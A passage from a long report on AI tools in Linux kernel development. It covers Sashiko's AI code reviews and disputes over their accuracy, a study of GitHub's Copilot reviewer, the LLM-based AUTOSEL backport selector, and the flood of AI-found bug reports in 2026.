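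Paul McKenney, a longtime kernel developer, said that somebody still has to fix these bugs, but perhaps not the person who sent the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer. A newcomer who sends a ten-line fix and gets back a list of five old bugs may well conclude that the fix was wrong.

### Reports of problems that don't exist

In March, Stoakes found what he called "a silly hallucination" in a Sashiko review of his own patches. It concerned VM_WARN_ON_ONCE(), a debugging check that prints a warning the first time it detects a condition that should never occur. Judging from his correction, the review treated the check's result as something code could use to decide what to do next, such as whether to stop, but the kernel's definition discards that result.

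Stoakes knew this, and anyone else could have looked up the definition in a minute or two. A contributor who trusted the review might have changed a working patch so that it no longer compiled.

Mistakes about hardware can take much longer to check. Marc Zyngier, who maintains the kernel's code for running virtual machines on Arm processors, complained that AI reviewers are particularly annoying when they get "creative about specifications". *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), a talk proposal for a conference in Prague in October, says that Sashiko sometimes reports a bug that depends on a processor detail that doesn't exist. The report is close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it, using a specification that runs to thousands of pages.

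Tabba, who works at Google and has contributed to Sashiko, thinks a report like this does more harm than a missed bug. That is true of maintainers' time, because an invented bug takes an expert away from real patches, while a missed one leaves maintainers no worse off than they were without Sashiko. But a missed security hole could do far more harm to the kernel's users than a wasted afternoon does to a maintainer. Even then, Tabba has a point about trust, because if enough reports are false, maintainers will ignore the tool and miss the real bugs it finds.

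He thinks much of the trouble comes from prompts that lack detail. If the prompts for a subsystem leave out a fact about the hardware, the LLM guesses. A better model would guess less often, but maintainers can improve only the prompts. At the Linux storage, filesystem and memory management summit in May, there was support for moving the prompts into the kernel source code. Developers did not decide what standard the prompts would have to meet or who would be responsible for them.

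Tabba proposes listing an owner for each subsystem's prompts in the MAINTAINERS file, alongside its reviewers. The owner would cite the specification or source code for each claim in the prompts and test each rule on a real patch with a known verdict. His own prompts for Arm code have caught real bugs, but one claim in them was wrong from the start and another became wrong when the code changed. He admits that there is no automatic way to check that a model with correct prompts will reach the right verdict.

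The plan is sensible, but it would create another job for people who know the code well. Tabba has offered to go first, with the prompts for Zyngier's area.

### Morton, Stoakes and compulsory answers

Stoakes's objection to compulsory answers began with one of his own patch sets. On 19 March he sent a second version of nine patches that tidied up a function for handling large memory pages. Andrew Morton, who led memory management, took them, and half a day later Sashiko's review listed several possible problems. The thread quickly turned into an argument about who decides what goes into the kernel (Stoakes, 2026, *mm/huge_memory*).

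Morton first suggested waiting a day or so for authors to read the AI review. On 21 March he said he wouldn't take patches that Sashiko had failed to apply, or any others until the author had resolved or "convincingly refuted" all the questions in Sashiko's review.

Stoakes replied that he had just worked a 13-hour day revising three patch sets, and that two of them failed the first condition even though they applied cleanly to Morton's own copy of the code. One likely cause, which authors couldn't fix, was that Morton had often already taken the previous version of a patch set, and Sashiko couldn't yet remove it before trying the new one.

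The second condition worried him more, because he thought only about half of Sashiko's comments were valid. A newcomer might keep rewriting a patch to satisfy wrong comments until a reviewer had to step in. Sashiko's comments might also contradict a human reviewer's, and if the tool produced new ones each time it ran, an author might never finish answering them. David Hildenbrand agreed, and found it particularly annoying when the review of a new version suddenly included "new slop".

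Stoakes was not against the tool. The day after its release, Stoakes (2026) replied to Gushchin's announcement, thanking him and saying he planned to fix bugs that Sashiko had found in his own patches. He was already using it when he reviewed other people's patches. He wanted the maintainers below Morton to decide which comments mattered, and to look only at the serious ones.

Another developer, Pedro Falcato, asked why patches needed an AI review when they didn't need one from the human experts on the code. Morton answered that the amount of unreviewed code getting in was "very very low". Mike Rapoport then counted the memory management changes that had no recorded review, leaving out DAMON, a memory monitoring tool whose patches come mostly from its own maintainer. The share was 40% in Linux 6.15 and 13% in 6.19, both higher than Morton had suggested. Rapoport credited the improvement to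 the extra maintainers and reviewers the subsystem had appointed in 2025.

### How often the comments are right

Morton mainly argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that a tool that is right half the time is worth checking. He then searched his emails for those in which he had pointed patch authors to a Sashiko review. In 22 cases the authors had replied that they needed to change something, in two they had replied that they didn't, and he couldn't classify one more. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet.

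Morton called this a "really high hit rate". Stoakes replied that including ten unanswered emails would make it 22 out of 35, or 63%, and that each of the 22 reviews might contain only one valid comment among several. In April, Brost (2026) also put Sashiko's success rate on graphics patches at about half in *khugepaged*, though he found even its wrong comments useful because they made people question their assumptions.

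| Who estimated | What they counted | Share that was useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's makers | Findings, in limited manual checks | More than 80% |
| Morton | 25 reviews that authors had answered | 88% |
| Stoakes | Those 25 and ten unanswered ones | 63% |
| Stoakes | Individual comments, from experience | About 50% |
| Brost | Reviews of graphics patches, from experience | About 50% |

Morton's 88% and Stoakes's 50% look incompatible, but they measure different things. Suppose each review contains three comments and each comment has a 50% chance of being valid. The chance that at least one of them is valid is

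1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%,

which is almost exactly Morton's figure. The close match is partly luck, since real reviews vary in length and Morton had chosen which ones to pass on. But it shows that both men could be describing the same tool accurately.

Morton's measure is better for keeping bugs out of the kernel, because one real bug is reason enough to hold a patch, while Stoakes's is better for estimating the work, because somebody has to check every comment. The makers' figure is higher than Stoakes's partly because he counts comments about real bugs as noise if the bugs are unrelated to the patch.

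Gushchin took a position between them. He thought it was reasonable to make authors deal with the critical and severe comments, but not to make them answer every comment, because the output changes from run to run. This seems right as long as the severity estimates are reliable, but Sashiko's makers haven't published a test of them.

If an AI review goes to the patch's author first, the author does the first round of checking. Stoakes wanted any emails to go privately to authors. For BPF, the part of the kernel that safely runs small programs supplied by users, a maintainer suggested sending reviews to the author and BPF's own list but not to individual maintainers. AI review may have helped BPF's developers start fixing bugs faster than people report them. Sending reviews to authors first works less well when they don't understand their own patches, because they can't tell which comments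 are wrong.

Morton did not stick to his first condition. In July he accepted a set of 33 patches from Stoakes even though Sashiko couldn't apply them, and joked that "His Royal AIness" should have managed (Stoakes, 2026, *mm*). The wider argument continued that month, when a dispute about Sashiko prompted Torvalds's message telling opponents of AI tools to copy the kernel or walk away, according to *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026).

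### Two models on networking patches

Networking patches get two AI reviews. In April, Kharat (2026) asked in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* how to check patches before sending them. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, explained that Google's Sashiko uses Gemini, while the networking developers run their own reviewer on Anthropic's Claude. The two "find different things", so a patch that passes one may still fail the other.

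Ideally, he wrote, a contributor would run Sashiko on models from all three leading companies and then combine the results in another pass. The networking developers couldn't afford that. He recommended that individual contributors use Mason's prompts directly, which would at least catch some problems before anyone else had to read the patch.

In January, Kicinski (2026), in *net*, put the cost of AI review at about $2 a patch. Networking developers merged 8,977 changes in the year to March, and contributors typically sent 1.5 to 2.4 versions of each. Reviewing every version once would cost roughly $27,000 to $43,000 a year, plus the cost of reviewing patches that were never merged. Using three models would cost about three times as much. Most volunteer projects could not afford this, though a large company easily could.

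Kicinski made the estimate while replying to Russell King, a contributor who had complained about how networking handled his patches. Kicinski conceded that AI reviews of code that already has bugs are "very painful" and said he wasn't sure what to do about it.

Sashiko's dependence on Google's money is also a risk. Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, expects the funding to end at some point, and recalls that Google once gave kernel developers free phones but later stopped. He hopes developers will still be able to do their own reviews by then. Since the code and prompts are open and work with several companies' models, another sponsor could take over fairly easily. It would be harder to replace experienced reviewers who had left because an AI tool seemed to be doing their job.

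### GitHub's Copilot reviewer

GitHub released a preview of its own AI reviewer, part of Copilot, on 26 February 2025. It comments on pull requests and suggests changes, but a person still decides whether to merge them. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (November 2026), Xu, Medappa and Tunc tried to measure how the reviewer affected maintainers' work.

Xu and colleagues collected about 975,000 pull requests from 3,937 projects, mostly written in Python, between March 2024 and February 2026. Of the maintainers they compared, 689 had handled at least one pull request that Copilot reviewed, and 1,902 had handled none. They measured how each maintainer's workload changed after Copilot first reviewed a pull request that the maintainer handled, then subtracted the change over the same months among maintainers who hadn't used it yet. This removes the effects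 of constant differences between maintainers and of trends that affected everyone.

| Measure | Change after Copilot first appeared |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed per maintainer | +10% |
| Pull requests from people | +8% |
| Pull requests from bots | +5% |
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Lines added per pull request from a person | −14% |
| Files changed per pull request from a person | −34% |

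The averages don't show how the effect changed over time. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, quickly fell back, and eventually dropped below the level in the comparison group, while those from bots kept rising. Nearly all of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a component when a new version comes out. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they sent 1.7% of all pull requests, so the study provides very little evidence about the kind of agents that worry DataFusion's maintainers.

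The increase was also small for most maintainers. A typical maintainer in the data reviewed only one or two pull requests a month, so a 10% rise means about one or two more a year, although a few maintainers handled far more. The study's definition doesn't make clear whether the extra review comments include Copilot's own. If they do, an increase in comments would be expected.

Pull requests from people were merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them. At any given moment, an open pull request with a Copilot review was 4.2% more likely to be merged than one without. If that rate were constant, a 24-hour wait would fall to about 23 hours. For pull requests from bots, the likelihood was 21.5% lower, which would lengthen a 24-hour wait to about 31 hours. Copilot's advantage shrank as pull requests added more lines.

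One example in the study shows how AI review can make more work. A contributor to OneTrainer, a tool for training image models, went back and forth with Copilot for so long that the pull request grew to cover several unrelated things. Each of Copilot's suggestions may have been reasonable, but somebody had to decide what the pull request was for. The maintainer asked the contributor to split it up, complaining that "it seems to attempt to do everything at once".

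### Did Copilot cause the increase?

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers speed up review but add to the maintenance burden by encouraging more submissions. They treat the tool's launch as a natural experiment because GitHub chose the date. But projects and their contributors chose whether and when to use the tool, and a maintainer who expects a busy month has more reason than usual to turn it on.

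Even without such planning, the study is more likely to date a maintainer's first use of Copilot to a busy month, because it counts a maintainer as a user from the first time Copilot reviews a pull request they handle. Someone who handles 50 pull requests in a month is more likely to come across a Copilot review than someone who handles two. Xu and colleagues leave out that first pull request, but not the rest of the busy month. This method would produce a jump in the first month that soon disappears, even if Copilot had no effect on contributors.

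Their explanation is that contributors were enthusiastic about instant feedback and then lost interest, which is also possible. The steady rise in bot pull requests is harder to attribute to one busy month, but projects that like automation may have adopted Copilot and more bots at around the same time.

The study's results were similar when it left out maintainers' work on projects they owned, which makes it less likely that owners were just reviewing their own bursts of activity. Another check, which used the share of each maintainer's pull requests that Copilot had reviewed, produced a larger estimated rise in pull requests from people. But that estimate (0.216) is smaller than its standard error (0.234), so it could easily be chance. The study marks it as highly significant, apparently by mistake.

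The slower merging of bot pull requests that Copilot reviewed is also weak evidence against Copilot. Xu and colleagues compared them with all the pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, most of which were written by people. Bот pull requests may take longer to merge with or without Copilot. A fairer comparison would be with bot pull requests that Copilot didn't review.

Maintainers in the study had somewhat more to review around the time they started using Copilot, but the study doesn't establish that Copilot was the reason. GitHub could test this by offering the reviewer to a random half of the projects that ask for it and comparing how many hours maintainers in each half spend on review.

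## AUTOSEL, the AI tool that picks Linux fixes to backport

After Torvalds merges a fix, somebody has to decide whether older kernels need it too. Greg Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin do much of this work for the stable kernels. Since 2018 Levin has used a tool called AUTOSEL to look for fixes that nobody asked them to backport. The tool has relied on LLMs since 2025.

### Fixes that nobody marked

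Many useful fixes arrive without the tag that requests a backport. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in 2023 of patches that "we all forget to tag". Finding them by hand is slow. In June 2025, Levin told a conference that somebody has to check about 100 patches a day for the stable kernels, and that perhaps five or ten of them are suitable (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). At five minutes per patch, this would take more than eight hours a day, nearly all of it spent on unsuitable patches.

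Willy Tarreau once maintained Linux 3.10 for users who needed it longer than usual. He recalled reviewing about 600 patches to end up with about 200, some of which he had to adapt. He couldn't produce as many releases as he wanted. There are now more fixes to sort through because AI drove much of the work in a November 2026 test version of Linux, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026).

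Authors sometimes leave the tag off on purpose. In 2025 AUTOSEL proposed backporting a fix for an AMD graphics bug that could stop a computer from suspending when memory was short. The fix's author had left it untagged because he wanted people to use the change in the newest kernel for a release cycle or so first. He planned to ask for a backport after that if AUTOSEL hadn't picked it up. An AI tool could not have detected this plan from the patch.

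### From word statistics to LLMs

Levin and Julia Lawall presented the first AUTOSEL in 2018. It used word statistics and an older kind of neural network to guess which changes were fixes. In *Quote of the week*, Ts'o (2026) uses this history to argue against people who want to ban all code built with AI's help. He writes that they would have to go back to the kernel in Debian 8, because neural networks have helped choose fixes for long-term kernels since 2018.

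Outsiders couldn't inspect the old version, which Levin (2023) described as "a complete mess on a VM". In May 2025 he released a complete rewrite as open source. Levin (2025) describes how it works in five steps:

1. It collects the change's description, code, author and list of files.
2. It searches the kernel's history for similar changes.
3. It writes a prompt containing the new change and this background.
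4. It sends the prompt to one or more LLMs.
5. It combines their answers into a recommendation.

For the search, a model converts each change into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Changes with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common way to compare two vectors, a and b, is to calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A result near 1 means the changes are very alike, and a result near 0 means they have little in common. Suppose each vector had only three numbers. A new fix for a memory leak is (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), an old leak fix is (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and an old spelling correction is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The new fix scores 0.99 against the old leak fix and 0.27 against the spelling correction. This kind of search can find a fix whose author wrote that a driver "never frees its buffer", which a search for the word "leak" would miss.

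Levin said several LLMs vote on each change, and people consider it if it gets enough votes. He compared the tool to another stable maintainer who remembers every backporting decision ever made. Those decisions presumably include some bad picks by the old AUTOSEL. The team that assigns CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws, uses much of the same system to look for changes that resemble earlier security fixes.

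AUTOSEL seems to have changed again since then. Late in 2025, its explanation for a patch by Shahar Shitrit listed the code analysis tools that the LLM had used. By March 2026, the explanations read like a report from a single agent that had searched the code, its history and the mailing lists, and they didn't mention a vote.

### A three-line colour fix

On 24 March 2026, Levin proposed backporting a colour fix for AMD graphics cards (*[PATCH AUTOSEL 6.19] drm/amd/display*). Image files store brightness on a curve, so the card has to convert stored values into light levels and back. On the common "gamma 2.2" curve, a stored value of 0.5 becomes a light level of 0.5^2.2 ≈ 0.22, while a light level of 0.5 becomes a stored value of 0.5^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.73. The driver's lists of supported conversions had the two directions swapped, which gave some programs the wrong colours. The fix corrected three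 entries in those lists.

The author had not requested a backport or named the change that introduced the bug. AUTOSEL examined the fix in nine phases.

| Phase | What AUTOSEL reported |
|---|---|
| Description | Presented as a fix; a KDE developer tested it and two display experts reviewed it |
| Code | Three values changed in one file, matching the pattern of the entries around them |
| History | The bug dates from November 2025, and the same developer wrote the bug and the fix |
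| Discussion | A public bug report describes the swap; nobody had suggested a backport |
| Use | Programs that draw the desktop, such as KDE Plasma, depend on these lists |
| Stable kernels | Linux 6.18 and earlier don't contain the file; 6.19.9 still has the bug |
| Subsystem | Important and changing often |
| Impact and risk | Wrong colours but no crash; extremely low risk |
| Conclusion | Meets all six conditions on a checklist based on the stable rules: YES |

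The check of the stable kernels probably saved the most work, because it showed that only one series needed the fix. AUTOSEL also listed reasons not to backport the fix, such as the new feature having few users so far.

The verdict looks right, but parts of the explanation are overstated. It describes the fix as having "zero regression risk", which is true of hardly any code change, and gives no source for its claim that AMD's cards are the most widely used on Linux desktops. The explanation appears below the warning "LLM Generated explanations, may be completely bogus".

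A proposal like this goes by email to the people who wrote and merged the fix, and to the relevant mailing lists. Anyone can object. Levin usually lets proposals "soak" to catch follow-up fixes and other concerns, then goes through them himself. The ones he keeps must still pass the normal stable review. If nobody answers, the backport can go ahead, so stopping a bad one may depend on someone reading more than 100 lines of explanation for a three-line fix.

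### A clean-up that AUTOSEL rejected

AUTOSEL gave the opposite verdict, NO, on a five-line clean-up by Nathan Chancellor. His change removed a check for compiler options that every supported compiler now has, which made building the kernel slightly faster. AUTOSEL found the change correct, small and already in the official code. But it fixed no bug that bothers people and added no support for a new device, so it failed the main condition for inclusion in a stable kernel.

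The change still went out as a proposed backport, with Levin's sign-off and the LLM's NO in the same email. According to the LLM's explanation, AUTOSEL had already put the change into Linux 6.17, and somebody should reject or remove it. The LLM may have mistaken Levin's working copy for the released kernel.

In the same batch, AUTOSEL approved a change to 20 files that didn't fix a bug either. The stated reason was that a companion patch, already on its way to the stable kernel, would not build without it. That patch made certain BPF operations about a third faster, which seems to conflict with the rule that backports should fix real bugs.

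### Choosing a fix and adapting it

A fix that AUTOSEL picks may not work on an older kernel without changes. The surrounding code may be different, or the fix may call a function that the older kernel lacks.

In March, AUTOSEL also proposed backporting a fix for a bug in how the kernel handled messages from keyboards and mice. When a message was shorter than expected, the kernel filled the rest with zeros and could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The faulty code dated from 2008, so every stable kernel had it, and AUTOSEL rated the problem critical. But the fix used a logging function that first appeared in Linux 6.18, and the proposal covered only 6.18 and 6.19. AUTOSEL called replacing that function for older kernels trivial, but someone would still have to do it and test the result.

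The fix also rejects short messages outright, and some devices may depend on the old behaviour. The maintainer had accepted this risk and was prepared to apologise if some devices stopped working. AUTOSEL counted his acceptance in favour of the backport. The risk may be reasonable in the newest kernel, but people often choose a stable kernel to avoid problems such as a keyboard that stops working.

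Levin also has a script that adapts some fixes to older kernels. When Kroah-Hartman reports that a fix won't apply, the script waits a few days and then tries to make it apply. In April 2025 a developer who had backported fixes by hand complained that Levin had ignored his versions and pulled in unnecessary changes to make the original fixes apply. The developer called this "a little insulting". Levin apologised and said that some things got missed between himself and Kroah-Hartman.

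Another of his bots tests backports that other people send. In July 2025 it warned that it couldn't find the original version of one patch, and the annoyed sender pointed out that the patch's description explained why.

Researchers are also working on how to choose fixes. PatchScope, which was on the programme of the software testing conference ISSTA (2025), uses an LLM to help sort Linux patches for the stable kernels. An LLM that does this well may still be unable to rewrite a fix for five-year-old code, since recognising a fix doesn't require understanding everything that has changed in the code around it.

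### Speed, accuracy and regressions

There seem to be no public figures showing that the LLM version gets fixes to users sooner. Levin says it processes hundreds of changes quickly and catches fixes that people miss. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure how long fixes take to reach a release. The dates of a few 2026 proposals give a rough idea of that time.

| Change | Author posted it | AUTOSEL proposed it | Days |
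|---|---|---|---|
| AMD colour fix | 11 March | 24 March | 13 |
| Network switch setting | 1 April | 20 April | 19 |
| io_uring timeout fix | 4 May | 11 May | 7 |
| Logitech keyboard support | 12 May | 20 May | 8 |

These waits include the time the patches took to get into the official code, so choosing them was fairly quick, and the human part of the process took longer. Picking the network switch setting was a mistake, because it made sense only with a feature that the older kernel didn't have. The patch's author, Daniel Golle, replied 15 minutes after the proposal, but Levin didn't drop the patch until 31 days later. If good picks wait that long too, a faster LLM wouldn't get them to users much sooner.

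The long wait is partly a response to earlier criticism. In 2023 a developer complained that seven days was too little time to object, because people take holidays. Waiting longer gives authors more time to spot a bad pick, but users also live with the bug for longer.

It is also unclear what share of AUTOSEL's picks are right. A networking maintainer wrote that a large batch in May 2025 felt much worse than the one before, with "easily 50% of false positives", though he called this a very subjective feeling. Levin first responded by asking which of two recent batches he meant.

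Even if half its picks are wrong, AUTOSEL could save the stable team a lot of reading. By Levin's figures, 5% to 10% of the patches the team checks are suitable, so finding ten good ones takes 100 to 200 reviews. With AUTOSEL it would take 20. But the ten bad picks also go to authors and maintainers, who otherwise wouldn't have to think about them. Nobody knows how many good fixes the tool misses.

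The best-known argument about regressions (new bugs that a change introduces) concerns the old version of AUTOSEL. In February 2023 Levin compared AUTOSEL's picks with changes that their authors had tagged for stable. Eric Biggers, a kernel developer, read Levin's figures as showing that the two groups had similar regression rates per change. Biggers argued that this was bad for AUTOSEL, because nearly all the tagged changes were fixes and many of AUTOSEL's picks were not.

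Suppose that 2 out of every 100 changes cause a regression, both among the tagged changes and among AUTOSEL's picks. If all the tagged changes are fixes, they cause 2 regressions for every 100 fixes. If only half of AUTOSEL's picks are fixes, they cause 4, so users would take twice the risk for each bug fixed. The argument is sound, but it depends on a reliable count of how many picks are real fixes, and neither side had one.

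Torvalds made a related point in May 2026, when he complained about trivial fixes arriving late in the testing of Linux 7.1. As Thorsten Leemhuis quoted him, a "low chance" of causing problems is still not "zero chance". Adding harmless-looking changes to a stable kernel carries the same risk. If, hypothetically, one backport in 500 broke something, the 31,000 changes in the 5.10 stable series would have broken about 62 things.

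In 2023, AUTOSEL picked a change although nothing suggested it was a bug fix. The stable team backported it even though someone had replied to the AUTOSEL email to say it was broken, and the mailing lists already contained a report of the regression and a pending correction, according to a summary that Pavel Machek, a longtime critic of the process, quoted in an email. An automated search of the lists would have found these warnings and might have prevented the backport.

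The LLM version does search them, but it can't always access them. For the keyboard change described in Levin, in *[PATCH AUTOSEL 7.0-6.12] HID*, the archive blocked part of the search with Anubis, a program that websites use to keep out AI scrapers. AUTOSEL found the original discussion by another route and reported that it couldn't check the stable list.

People also make mistakes in stable releases without AI. In March 2026 Levin published a faulty release and called it human error. In messages quoted by rolexhamster (2026) in *no codified stable release process?*, he said he had less automation than Kroah-Hartman and had done many of the steps by hand.

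### The work of answering AUTOSEL

AUTOSEL saves the stable team time partly because the team asks other people to check the tool's picks. Levin's batch of 20 May 2026 contained more than 60 proposals. If two people spent five minutes on each, they would spend more than ten hours in total. Most proposals got no reply, which could mean that people agreed with them or that nobody read them.

Judging by their titles, five changes in that batch only corrected documentation, and another removed a redundant line from working code. Users of an old kernel would gain little from any of these, and the stable rules AUTOSEL quoted against Chancellor's clean-up seem to exclude most of them.

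People complained about AUTOSEL before it used an LLM. In March 2023 Biggers told Levin that many contributors considered it "actually worse than nothing", and Levin objected that people were complaining because he didn't carry out their suggestions fast enough in his spare time. Biggers thought the tool was using up that time by picking too many changes. Levin has repeatedly asked critics for data instead of anecdotes. That is a fair request, but he can collect the data much more easily than a maintainer who has just received one bad proposal.

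The explanations drew a new kind of complaint in July 2025. A developer who received the proposal for the AMD suspend fix said it read like a passionate plea from someone who had dealt with the bug, but was full of falsehoods. The proposal wasn't labeled as written by an LLM. He saw the tool as a way for Levin to get others to do his thinking, and said he would automatically object to any more proposals like it.

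Levin replied that he hadn't read the explanation. He mostly used AUTOSEL as a yes or no signal and read its explanations only when he didn't understand a pick. He agreed that this one was flawed but said the patch clearly fixed a real problem, and that people reviewed and tested every pick before it went into a stable kernel. He promised to label the LLM's text, which led to the warning. He also added the developer to a list of people whose patches AUTOSEL skips.

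Machek (2025) complained that an LLM had written some of the emails sent in Levin's name and that these weren't clearly marked, and asked whether the mailing list needed rules for bots. Shuah Khan, writing for the kernel's Code of Conduct Committee, replied that Levin was a person using an LLM for help, and asked Machek to make amends for his tone. Machek then accused Levin of sending invented claims without checking them and of responding to criticism by no longer copying in his critics. Machek had no proof that patches went in unchecked, but his suspicion was understandable because Levin had admitted to not reading text that he expected recipients to read.

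Maintainers can also opt whole subsystems out of AUTOSEL, and Kroah-Hartman says many have done so because they tag their fixes properly. This works well unless an author forgets a tag, since AUTOSEL won't look for that fix.

### The break in May 2026

Jens Axboe maintains io_uring, a part of the kernel that lets programs hand over many read and write requests at once. In May he merged two patches that fixed the same clock error in different places, and AUTOSEL proposed backporting only one. On 12 May he asked Levin to take both or neither. Three days later he asked again, and Levin apologised and agreed to take the other patch too.

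On 20 May, AUTOSEL proposed the same single patch again. Axboe repeated his request and waited three more days before asking what was going on with the stable kernels. Levin explained that he dealt with replies weeks after sending the proposals because there were too many to answer promptly. He called AUTOSEL a "best effort" attempt to catch fixes that had slipped through, and offered to have it skip io_uring.

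Axboe wrote that anyone who couldn't manage basic replies shouldn't be running AUTOSEL. Levin answered, "You know, you're probably right", and said he would take a break from it. It is unclear whether he has started again.

The LLM's explanation had strongly recommended taking the companion patch as well, but the recommendation was in the last paragraph of a message several pages long, and the process still sent out one patch by itself. A script that acted on the recommendation might have prevented the argument, but Levin would still have been the only person there to answer replies.

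Vlastimil Babka, a memory management developer, welcomed the pause. He saw a difference between suggesting forgotten fixes and "mindlessly applying everything AUTOSEL flags". That phrase is unfair to Levin, who dropped Golle's patch when he finally reached the reply. But maintainers who hear nothing for weeks can't tell whether anyone is reading their objections.

Leemhuis sympathized with both sides and thought AUTOSEL might be worth having because it found enough forgotten fixes. He wondered whether developers should run such a tool earlier, so they could add the right tags before a patch reached the official code. The author would then respond to the tool's findings while the change was still fresh in mind, and the stable team would have fewer untagged fixes to find. Another developer suggested making every author state whether a patch is a fix. A third doubted this would work, since many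 authors already struggle to explain why they are making a change.

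## Linux bug reports, and the first area to fix them faster than they arrive

Many of the fixes that AUTOSEL sorts through begin as bug reports, and in 2026 AI tools produced reports faster than kernel developers could handle them. More and more of these reports were correct, so developers couldn't dismiss them. By November one area of the kernel, BPF, seemed to be catching up.

### The security list in May

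The kernel's security team has a private mailing list for urgent flaws, so it can prepare a fix before attackers hear about the problem. When Torvalds released a test version of Linux 7.1 on 17 May 2026, he wrote that AI reports had made the list almost unmanageable. Different people were running similar tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs. Under new documentation, they were to report AI-found bugs openly instead, according to Linux Compatible.

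Privacy made the duplicates worse, because people outside the team couldn't see that others had already reported a bug. As ilSoftware.it's *Linux, qualcosa sta cambiando* (2026) explains, for each report someone had to reproduce the problem, find the code responsible and check whether a fix already existed. If five people report the same flaw and each report takes 20 minutes to check, the team spends 80 minutes on duplicates. Comparing titles doesn't help much, since two people may describe different symptoms of the same faulty line.

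Duplicates are also the main argument against secrecy. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) reports that, in the security team's experience, several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bug, "often on the same day". An attacker with the same tools could probably find it too, so keeping it private mostly delays the fix. This argument is weaker for a flaw that took an expert weeks to find with an AI tool, but the rule covers those flaws too.

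In late November Torvalds merged Willy Tarreau's rewrite of the reporting guide. The fix for an AI-found bug now goes to the public lists without an explanation of how to exploit the flaw, while the report and a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) go privately to the maintainers. A skilled attacker may still work out the flaw from the fix. But posting the fix openly lets public tests and Sashiko check it before anyone merges it, a reason given in It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.

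The project had caused some of the overload itself. Two other documents, including the main guide to submitting patches, gave the security list's address, so people could write to it without reading the rules. Tarreau removed both references. First-time reporters must now send one report and wait until someone confirms it is in good shape. A report will probably be dropped if its sender leaves questions unanswered for seven days.

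Reporters must also name the exact kernel versions affected and supply a reproducer. If the reproducer doesn't work, the guide tells them to seriously question whether the bug exists. This is a good filter against invented bugs, and like DataFusion's automatic checks it applies to everyone equally. But it won't reduce the number of reports of real bugs. The guide also welcomes a proposed fix with each report, and each fix gives maintainers a patch to review as well.

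### Growth in CVEs and changes

In August Greg Kroah-Hartman showed a slide in which CVEs per kernel release rose from roughly 500 in the 6.x series to more than 1,500 for Linux 7.2, according to LinuxStans. That is about 24 a day over the release's nine-week cycle. The kernel's CVE team is deliberately cautious and assigns a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, so the count partly measures how many old bugs people are fixing, and the increase doesn't mean that Linux became three times as dangerous.

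The total number of changes grew too, as the merge-window counts in TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) show.

| Linux version | Changes in the merge window | Increase on previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 12,468 | |
| 7.1 | 13,963 | 12% |
| 7.2 | 14,395 | 3% |
| 7.3 | 16,267 | 13% |
| 7.4 | about 19,700 | 21% |

Torvalds thought AI was the main reason for the 7.4 figure. But he also pointed out that developers expected 7.4 to be the next long-term support version, which usually makes people hurry to get their work in (quoted in Larabel, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*). The day after the window closed, Kroah-Hartman said he planned to choose 7.3 instead.

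Fixes also kept coming during the weeks of testing that followed, when each test version should be smaller than the last. The sixth test version of Linux 7.2 was the biggest of its kind in years by number of changes. The seventh, on 9 August, brought more than 400 fixes from over 230 people, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). Torvalds called this the new normal and wasn't thrilled about it.

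### Real bugs that are hardly worth fixing

Many of the new fixes correct what a program does after something else has gone wrong. For example, a sound card's driver might request two blocks of memory when it starts, and if the second request fails, it doesn't release the first. This is a real bug, but it only happens if the computer runs out of memory at that moment, and it then wastes perhaps a few hundred bytes.

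A reviewer still has to check that the fix releases the right block, and only once. A mistake there could crash a driver that has worked for fifteen years. Jakub Kicinski estimated in August that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one networking queue, or 216 to 324, were low-priority fixes or clean-ups driven by AI. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 36 to 54 hours, which the networking maintainers could have spent on bugs that people run into.

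In May, Torvalds complained about trivial fixes arriving late in testing. He raised the subject again on 24 November, when Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, sent a batch with 41,197 added lines for the fifth test version of Linux 7.4. About nine tenths of the batch was tests. Ts'o said most of the bug fixes in it were AI-generated and that the tests made such patches safer to check.

Torvalds merged Ts'o's AI-heavy pull request but said he would ignore the next one like it, according to LinuxStans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026). He wrote that both people and AI keep adding bugs when they fix things. A bug that stayed hidden for years is subtle by definition, so its fix touches something subtle and can also be wrong. That is a good reason to hold fixes for rare problems until the next merge window. The batch also fixed a way of losing data,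 which shouldn't have to wait, but Ts'o could have sent that fix by itself.

Some reports concern code that apparently nobody uses. The vme_user driver let programs talk to hardware on the VMEbus, a 1980s standard for connecting boards in industrial and military computers. Gerke reports in *Zu hoher Wartungsaufwand* that developers knew of no remaining users and that the driver no longer had a maintainer. LLMs kept flagging it as a way in for attackers. Someone had to examine each report, and fixes are hard to test without the hardware.

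Kroah-Hartman deleted the driver, nearly 9,000 lines of code, from Linux 7.4. This was sensible, because no one will have to answer reports about it again. Anyone who still needs it, perhaps for an old factory machine, could stay on an older kernel for a while. Most unused code is harder to identify, though. Tarreau's guide takes a milder approach to old drivers. If a file has only one maintainer and nobody has changed it for more than a year, people can report its bugs publicly from the start.

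### What BPF is

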